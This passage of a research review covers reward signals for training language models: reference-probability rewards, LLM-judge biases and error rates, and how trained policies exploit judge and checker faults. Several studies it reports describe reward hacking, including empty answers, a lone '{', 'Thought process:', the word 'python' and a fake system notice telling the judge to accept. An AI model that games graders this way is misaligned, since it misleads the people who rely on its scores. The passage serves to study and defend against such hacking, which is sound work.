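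The formula fits the problem poorly. A policy that prefers "g, towards the ground" will usually give it a higher probability than it gives the reference, so $\Delta$ is zero and there is no bonus. A wrong answer slightly less probable than the reference does earn a bonus. The bonus is also at most 0.001, so it can noticeably affect a GRPO update only when the chains' other rewards are nearly equal.

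Even so, DARL's reported scores with Qwen2.5-7B are higher than RLPR's. The average rose from 50.0 to 51.3 on six reasoning tests and from 37.0 to 46.5 on seven tests of logic, coding and writing. Most of the reasoning gain comes from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems.

On three of the tests, the bonus accounts for only about a third of DARL's improvement over RLPR. Huang and colleagues also trained DARL without the bonus, which should be much the same as RLPR. That version averaged 59.2 on these tests, compared with 52.8 for the published RLPR scores and 62.6 for full DARL. The rest of the improvement must come from some other difference in training or evaluation. Adding the bonus to VeriFree raised its average on the seven tests by 1.2 points.

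A test with rephrased reference answers gives more direct evidence that DARL accepts more wordings. A language model rephrased the answers, and people who checked 2,000 of the rephrasings found them all valid. During training, DARL's policy gave such rephrasings a higher probability than RLPR's policy did.

### Gaining reward without reasoning better

The vanishing chains show that a policy can earn a higher reward while its reasoning gets worse. When the policy supplies the probability, it can also do this by memorising the reference answers. On MATH, Tang and colleagues got better results when they gave the supervised term little or no weight. They suspect that a larger weight leads the model to memorise the answer regardless of what the chain says.

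A log-probability reward can also favour hedging. Suppose the policy gives equal odds to the ball's acceleration being zero or 9.8 m/s² downwards. If it picks one at random and argues for it, the reference might get a probability of 0.99 or 0.01. If it leaves both possibilities open, the probability might be 0.5. The average probability is 0.5 either way, so VeriFree's reward doesn't favour hedging. The average log-probability is −2.31 for picking a side and −0.69 for hedging, so a policy trained on it would learn to hedge. This may express the policy's uncertainty honestly, but it doesn't make the policy better at physics.

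Piao and Park mention another risk. GeneralThinker's adjustments to individual tokens favour those that become more probable when the model can see the answer, and these may be formatting or words that give the answer away instead of useful steps.

Gupta and Joshi's survey describes many experiments in which policies exploited judges, unit tests or rule checkers, but cites no direct test of whether policies hack a reference-probability reward. The nearest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tracked the VeriFree reward and accuracy on MMLU-Pro while training an 8-billion-parameter model. The two had a correlation of 0.82, so the reward was not rising without accuracy in that run. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between RLPR's reward and answer length, but they measured this only on answers from a model that had not been trained on that reward.

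### How the grader changes the ranking

These methods are hard to compare across papers because the papers grade final answers differently. Kwiatkowski and colleagues required an exact match with the reference, as did Piao and Park. Exact matching counts equivalent answers as wrong, so a policy can improve its score by learning the dataset's notation. Yu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the grader, with GPT-4.1 for harder tests such as TheoremQA. Huang and colleagues name Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as their grader, but the scores they list for RLPR on the six reasoning tests are identical to those Yu and colleagues published.

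The choice of test grader can change which training method looks better. Tang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 22,000 mathematics problems, at least 40% of which had answers a rule checker couldn't verify. When the rule checker also graded the test, the policy trained on its rewards improved faster than the one trained with JEPO. When a language model regraded every answer the rule checker had rejected, JEPO improved faster and finished slightly ahead.

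## Judge biases and error rates on fixed answers

Researchers can measure a judge's errors without training a policy. They give the judge a fixed set of answers, change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, and see whether it does. This works even for letters of advice, where nobody can say for certain which of two good letters is better, and it reveals biases in taste, such as a preference for bullet points. On questions with a known answer, like the one about the ball, researchers can also count the wrong verdicts.

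According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that LLM judges were influenced by the order of the answers, preferred longer answers and favoured their own. In tests from 2025 and 2026, some of these biases have shrunk while others remain large.

### Swapping the order

The test for order bias is to show the judge the same pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) gives a simple way to separate a real preference from a preference for a position. The verdict counts as +2 if the judge finds answer A much better, +1 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, and −1 or −2 if it prefers B. Let $q$ be the judge's preference for one particular answer and $b$ its preference for whatever stands in position A. That answer comes first in the first verdict and second in the other, so

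$$v_1 = q + b, \quad v_2 = -q + b, \qquad q = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2}, \quad b = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2}.$$

Suppose the judge rates the first of two letters much better (+2), then rates the pair a tie (0) after the swap. Both $q$ and $b$ are 1, so the judge slightly favors that letter and also whichever letter comes first. If it had rated the letter shown first slightly better both times, $q$ would be zero and the verdicts would reflect only order bias.

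In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including the leading models of April 2026. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. This bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position about 69% of the time. Stronger models generally did better, but GPT-5.4 still had a bias of 0.083. Repeating the test doesn't expose the bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time.

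Averaging over many pairs can also hide order effects that cancel out. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) therefore measures how often a verdict fails to reverse when the two answers switch places. Over 1,120 pairs, this happened 25.3% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B and 76.2% with the older Llama 3 8B.

Order bias also depends on which answers are compared. In their survey of rewards, Pan and colleagues report that it is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, as answers from the same policy often are. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a collection of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts that depended on the order. In 794 of these cases it chose whichever summary came second, and in only one it chose whichever came first. Yet Norman and colleagues measured a bias of just 0.041 for the same model on chatbot answers.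 In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found a bias of at most 0.04 in five judges, but used pairs of identical answers, which are an easy test because a judge can detect the match and declare a tie.

Scoring one answer at a time avoids this problem but may introduce a similar one, because the instructions have to list the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes a test that rotates the list so that each score appears equally often in each position.

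### Length and style

Soumik also made pairs of answers with the same content. In 50 of them, one answer was a padded version about 2.8 times as long as the other. In another set, one answer used markdown, the notation behind headings and bullet points in chatbot replies, and the other was plain prose. The judges could declare a tie, and an unbiased judge would. The bias is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it prefers the other:

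| Judge | Bias towards longer answers | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The preference for markdown was the larger bias in four of the five judges. It might only mean that formatted answers are easier to read, so Soumik had two people compare a small sample of 30 pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73 to 97% for the other judges.

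Length bias varied more. Claude Sonnet 4's apparent preference for shorter answers is based on six of 50 pairs and may be due to chance. When one answer was shorter because it had been cut off, all five judges did well, choosing the complete answer 88 to 100% of the time.

Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of length bias. In all 21 of their judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011, which they contrast with the much larger effects reported in 2023. For Llama 3.3 70B the correlation was 0.0011, although the same model strongly preferred padded answers in Soumik's test. The correlation covers ordinary pairs, whose answers also differ in quality, so it can miss a preference that appears only when two answers have the same content. Soumik's pairs are better evidence on length bias because they isolate length.

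A judge's stylistic bias can also lead to a wrong verdict. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 systematically preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

### Preference for the judge's own text

It isn't enough to count how often a judge prefers its own answers, because they may really be better. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the judge with other judges instead:

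$$\Delta_{\text{self}} = \text{win rate from the same family's judge} - \text{average win rate from other judges}.$$

A family here means models from the same developer and series. The difference was +3.80 percentage points for Gemma, +2.63 for Llama and −2.78 for Qwen, so the Qwen judge was harder on its own family than the others were.

Other recent results disagree on whether judges favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds this preference even when judges check separate criteria, and on two of its tests the preference grew with answer length. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) finds no significant self-preference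 in any of three model families after subtracting human scores and the opinion of other judges.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having models make selections instead of writing text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, whoever had made it. Together with the small effect of hiding names on medical answers, this suggests that judges mostly respond to something in the text, such as a familiar style, and that explicit labels add a separate bias.

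A judge that gets a question wrong may accept the same wrong answer from any model, including itself, which can look like self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answers with how often it favours wrong answers from a similarly capable model, and counts only the difference as self-preference.

In self-rewarding training, a constant preference of this kind would do little harm. All the answers in a group come from the same model, so adding half a point to each score leaves the advantages unchanged. The preference matters more when a judge compares different models.

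### Changing the instructions

Researchers test a judge's sensitivity to wording by changing the prompt while keeping the answers fixed. In an extreme case, Yuan and colleagues tried two five-point prompts, and only one made their model a usable judge. The effects are smaller in newer judges. When Soumik asked Claude Sonnet 4 to analyse both answers step by step before deciding, its agreement with people on 400 pairs rose by 7.3 points. The same instruction made no significant difference to the other four judges in the study.

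A single word in a question can also change a model's answer. Pan and colleagues cite a study in which models making mathematical comparisons tended to answer "more" or "less" depending on which word the question used, even when the questions were logically equivalent.

### How RAND's harness runs such tests

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software, published by the research institute RAND, that builds these tests for any judge. The software starts with answers that already have a label or score. A language model rewrites each answer in a specified way, a second model checks that the rewrite does what it should, and a person can accept, edit or reject it. The judge then scores the new answers, and the software reports how often its score matches the expected one.

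Most rewrites shouldn't change the score. They add blank lines, spaces or indentation, paraphrase the text, or make it longer or shorter without changing its content. A label flip makes a good answer clearly break the rules or a bad one comply, so the verdict should reverse. The software also submits some answers several times unchanged.

Dev and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Three of the test sets were FORTRESS, which covers security risks, HarmBench, which covers harmful content, and PERSUADE, a set of school essays graded from 1 to 6. These are averages over the four judges:

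| Change to the answer | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Layout (three tests) | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Label flip | 50.0% | 63.3% | – |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes generally disturb judges more than paraphrasing does, with FORTRESS as an exception. But in the first row, judges gave unchanged essays the expected score only 37.5% of the time, so their low accuracy after layout changes can't be attributed to the layout. On HarmBench, layout changes did lower accuracy by 7 to 18 points compared with no change, but each test used only about ten answers per judge, so one answer can move a judge's accuracy by about ten points.

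The fourth set, AgentHarm, contains records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. The software inserted rule violations into 16 of them. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet here, caught 11, and the other judges caught 14 each. People had to correct 14 of the 16 edited records before the judging, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered with the edits. Automatic tests of judges may therefore need more human work on harmful material than on essays.

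### Wrong verdicts on checkable answers

A judge's agreement with human preferences is a poor guide to whether it can recognise a correct answer. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on both. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, all of them agreed with people on 79 to 85% of pairs. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, their accuracy ranged from 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B to 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench by chance-corrected agreement and twentieth on JudgeBench.

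The usual chance-corrected measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement on MT-Bench was 84.9%, but its kappa was only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance. For that to be the whole explanation, chance agreement would have to be 69%, which is too high for labels spread over two answers and a tie. Their raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, so ties probably explain much of the gap.

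For training, it also matters which way the judge errs. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Rule checker | 0% | 10.4% |

If a policy is right 40% of the time, this language model would correctly accept 34% of the policy's answers and mistakenly accept another 20%, so more than a third of the answers it accepted would be wrong. The rule checker accepts more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones, so there is no reason to replace it on these problems.

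Gupta and Joshi report that rule checkers accept only 35 to 58% of right answers to general science questions, compared with 86 to 93% in mathematics. In one audit of 226,000 answers that a rule checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct. Language models usually err towards accepting answers, but AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

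### Answers with nothing in them

A basic test of a judge is to give it an answer with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried ten such answers, including a blank space, a colon, the word "Solution" and the phrase "Let's solve this problem step by step." They had noticed a policy earning rewards with such openings during training. The judges were given the question and the reference answer each time, so they only had to check whether the response contained the reference answer.

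The table shows how often judges accepted these answers across five sets of questions, and how well the same judges agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers:

| Judge | Accepted on average | Accepted in the worst case | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
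| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Trained judge of Ma and colleagues | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| Trained judge of Su and colleagues | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted about two-thirds of the empty answers. A test on ordinary answers would not have revealed this. On average, judges trained to check answers against a reference accepted fewer empty answers, from 0.1% to 14.3%, but Ma and colleagues' judge accepted "Thought process:" as the answer to 87% of one set of competition problems. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may do better.

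Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had good agreement and few false acceptances, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted more empty answers. Asking the judge to reason and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average false-acceptance rate to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Leaving the question out of the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average rate on school mathematics problems from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps a judge given the question solves it, finds that its own solution matches the reference, and outputs "YES" without properly checking the response. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs the question to understand such answers.

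### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

How well a judge catches wrong answers can depend heavily on which model wrote them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B correctly rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that every model got wrong at least once.

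Weaker models often contradict themselves or make obvious arithmetic mistakes. A stronger model may overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there, so its solution looks sound. Some of the drop in the judge's accuracy could also come from wrong answer keys, because a correct solution is then counted as an error and the judge is marked wrong for accepting it. Such cases probably make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors than of a weak model's.

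Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers from either of two models, and the weaker model is right 40% of the time. If the judge rejects 68% of that model's wrong answers, about 66% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 26 percentage points. If the stronger model is right 80% of the time and the judge rejects 17% of its wrong answers, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of only two points. A better judge may not help much with the stronger model. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage as a judge over the small Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the judged model got stronger.

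This could be a problem in training, because the policy is supposed to improve. But Zhou and colleagues compared different models, and nobody has directly measured the effect in a single policy as it learns.

Problem difficulty mainly affects how judges grade right answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judges in this study rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Judges tend to work out their own solution and compare the answer with it. In 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake.

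### Checking a single criterion

Splitting a judgement into criteria makes each decision smaller, but the judge can still get it wrong. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges on 3,486 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on criteria that were met and the accuracy on those that weren't, so random guessing scores 50%.

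On the easier part of the test, ten judges scored between 63.8% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 89.9% (Qwen3-235B). On the harder part, twelve judges scored between 55.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 84.8% (OpenAI's o3). Four judges were tested on both parts. One of them, GPT-4o, is commonly used as a judge, and it scored 84.4% on the easier part and 56.0% on the harder part.

These scores probably understate how well judges do on everyday criteria, because the researchers deliberately kept disputed cases. Four models first checked each answer against its whole list of criteria, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed. The four models then checked each of these criteria alone. If they now agreed, the case went into the easier part. If they still disagreed, it went into the harder part only when o3 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed on the label. So o3 helped set the labels on which it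 came first. People agreed with a sample of the labels 85% of the time, which also limits how much a high score can mean.

A judge's results depend heavily on whether it receives the criteria one at a time or all at once. On a sample from both parts, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it reasoned about one criterion at a time and 70.4% when it reasoned about the whole list at once. In a separate experiment, three judges checked the same answers by a small Qwen model. When they checked whole lists without reasoning, the share of criteria they judged as met ranged from 55% to 80%. When they reasoned and checked each criterion separately, the range narrowed to 62% to 74%.

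### Why nine judges can be worth two

A panel of judges should cancel out individual mistakes if the judges make different ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

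If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and every two judges' errors have a correlation of $\phi$, the average error of $k$ judges has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big(1 + (k-1)\phi\big).$$

With independent judges, $\phi$ is zero and the variance falls to $\sigma^2/k$. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}.$$

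The average correlation in Kohli's panel was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. On RewardBench, whose pairs of chatbot answers are closer to the judges' training data, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 votes.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when all nine gave the same label, they were right only 90.9% of the time. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, because no weighting can correct a mistake that all the judges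 make.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed. A panel can still be useful when nobody knows which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% individually, so the majority vote beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average, but it required running nine judges instead of one.

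## Which judge errors a policy learns to exploit

On their own, the error rates in the previous section predict little about training. Random mistakes by the judge mostly slow the policy's learning. If the mistakes depend on something the policy can produce, such as a particular word, the policy may learn to produce that instead of good answers.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a judge accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $b$ of right ones, whatever the answers look like. A right answer then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. The difference is

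$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b,$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. If a share $s$ of the answers is right, the average reward is $a + Js$. Subtracting it leaves $J(1-s)$ for the average right answer and $-Js$ for the average wrong one. A perfect judge would give $1-s$ and $-s$, so random errors multiply both by $J$.

The language-model judge with error rates of 33.6% and 16.2% has a $J$ of 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.50. If 40% of the answers are right, right answers get +0.30 and wrong ones −0.20, instead of the +0.60 and −0.40 they would get from a judge that made no errors.

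GRPO then divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards. When 40% of answers are right, $\sigma$ is about the same for both judges, so the noisy judge's signal is half as strong as the perfect judge's. When only 5% are right, the perfect judge accepts 5% of the group and $\sigma$ is 0.22, while the noisy judge accepts 36% and $\sigma$ is 0.48. In a large group, the noisy judge's signal is then 23% as strong. Random errors therefore weaken the signal more on hard questions than $J$ alone suggests.

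Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this to model how training changes the share $p$ of wrong answers to a question:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, training has no direction. The model implies that random errors change how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up, and the researchers estimate that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

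To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed some verdicts of the unit tests. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems at the start. These are averages of five runs after 1,410 steps:

| Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | $J$ | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
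| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The order is as predicted, but the runs were too short to show whether noisy rewards eventually lead to the same accuracy. The collapse at −0.1 is also faster than such a weak signal should cause. Rad and colleagues mention one possible reason, which is that a failing model may write overlong answers that the training software scores as zero.

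At a $J$ of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula, which divides by $\sigma$, suggests why. While most programs are wrong, a judge that accepts 70% of the wrong ones passes about three-quarters of all programs, and $\sigma$ is 0.44. A judge that makes only false negatives passes about 4%, and $\sigma$ is 0.19, which leaves a stronger signal. This advantage is smaller in groups of eight, the size used here, because most groups contain no program that the second judge accepts.

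Models also differ in how well they tolerate random errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which lowers $J$ to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained on correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, even though $J$ was higher, at 0.4.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

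Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, started with a perfect checker and added one fault at a time. They trained two small open models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base got 20.6% right and OLMo3-7B got 16.2%. After up to 500 steps, their accuracy was:

| Fault in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
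| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points, while accepting every answer that contained the word "python" destroyed the policy. The policy began to write short Python programs, which it couldn't run, and made up their output, rather than just adding the word to its usual solutions. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it in front of a normal solution, and its reasoning stayed mostly correct. Accuracy then stalled because almost every answer earned the full reward.

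$J$ can't explain the collapse. The faulty checker still accepts every right answer, so $J$ can't fall below zero, and the worst outcome the formula allows is no improvement. But the formula assumes the judge treats all wrong answers alike. In this experiment, ordinary working earned a reward about a fifth of the time at first, while writing Python always earned one. The policy could therefore raise its reward by switching to Python, which was easier than learning to answer correctly.

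Egashira and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on two properties of a trigger. One is how often the policy produces it before training. The other is its conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker. They tested 51 three-word phrases, with a separate OLMo run for each. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
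|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases tend to occur in right answers. They spread along with those answers, and accuracy stalled. The last two occur more often in wrong answers. The rarer of these two did no harm, because the policy learned to add correctly without it. The more frequent one led the policy to repeat its instructions over and over instead of answering.

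Policies are also less likely to exploit a fault that is unreliable. When "python" triggered a false positive only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the fault, and training was only slightly delayed. This is probably because writing "python" then gives an average reward of about 0.5, whereas a policy that learns to add can get around 0.9. A policy also has to write "python" to discover the fault. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never did so during training, so it was unharmed even when the word always triggered a false positive.

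Removing some of a checker's errors can make the trained policy worse. One checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start but produced a worse policy, especially with OLMo, probably because it trained the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

False negatives were much less harmful than false positives, even when they were systematic. One checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write repetitive English words, which confused the program that identified the language. Both models then improved at addition, but later than usual.

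Some natural errors give the policy no general trick to learn. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies unit tests that accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. The tests for a given problem tended to be about equally weak for all three model families. This suggests that the weaknesses are specific to particular problems and that exploiting them on one problem doesn't help the policy on others.

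### When accepted errors feed their own growth

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when wrong answers take up a growing share of the accepted ones. They assume that the checker accepts every right answer. Let $q$ be the wrong share of the accepted answers. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probability of right answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Then $q$ grows if and only if

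$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive when the changes that favour right answers over rejected answers also favour accepted errors over right answers. The second term is never negative, and it increases with $q$ if the gradients stay the same. Accepted errors can therefore contribute to more accepted errors. In a simulation with a very simple policy, correctness improved when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. With 30% it improved and then declined, and with 50% it declined throughout.

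Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint, which was a wrong answer with the right last two digits. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of right answers (30%), copied hints (30%) and answers the checker would reject (40%). After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were right. The model presumably learned to copy the hints because copying is easier than applying the rules.

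Training records alone can't show whether a policy has exploited a judge's errors, because the prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients would be identical if every verdict had been correct. Detecting the errors requires a gold evaluator.

### Exposure, and which error comes first

In most of these experiments, the researchers had built the faults themselves. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which existing errors of real judges a policy will exploit first. They predict this from exposure, the expected number of rewarded answers of a given kind in each training step:

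$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f.$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per step, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that have the pattern, and $f$ is the share of those answers that the judge accepts. The study covers 14 patterns that contain no solution, including a lone "{", the word "True", "Thought process:" and a fake system notice telling the judge to accept the answer. The judges compared each answer with a reference.

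The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced the patterns in only 19 of its 174,760 answers to mathematics problems. With 256 answers per step, the total exposure would be below 0.03 even if a judge accepted every answer that fitted a pattern. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced about a quarter with the patterns, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three starting policies so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how often judges accepted it.

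The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when accepted wrong answers of that kind rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 of the 33 runs with planted patterns. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12 runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in two. The three main runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation.

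In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern was more frequent and the judge accepted the other more often. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six. Two of the runs show how the calculation works:

| Judge and pattern | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | First exploited |
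|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: claim to be correct, without working | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

In the first run, "Thought process:" later replaced "{". Once most answers are "{", the average reward approaches 0.69, so "{" no longer scores above average, but a pattern that the judge accepts 86% of the time still does. Exposure therefore predicts which pattern the policy learns first, but not which one persists.

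High exposure also led to earlier exploitation. In the main runs, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers with a given pattern before the researchers counted that pattern as exploited. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 reached that point, but this threshold may partly reflect the length of the runs, because a constant exposure of 1 yields only 300 rewarded answers in 300 steps.

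The judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether a policy would exploit it. On hard questions, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy on ordinary answers in all three runs, and a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in one. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

However, the judge's acceptance rate alone also predicted whether a policy would exploit a pattern at all, with an AUC of 0.937 compared with 0.974 for exposure. The evidence also comes from one small policy, known patterns and only three starting points for the main runs. To test new predictions, the researchers blocked one pattern in each of four runs, and exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit next in three of them.

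Policies can also find judge errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers.

### Why hard questions encourage exploitation

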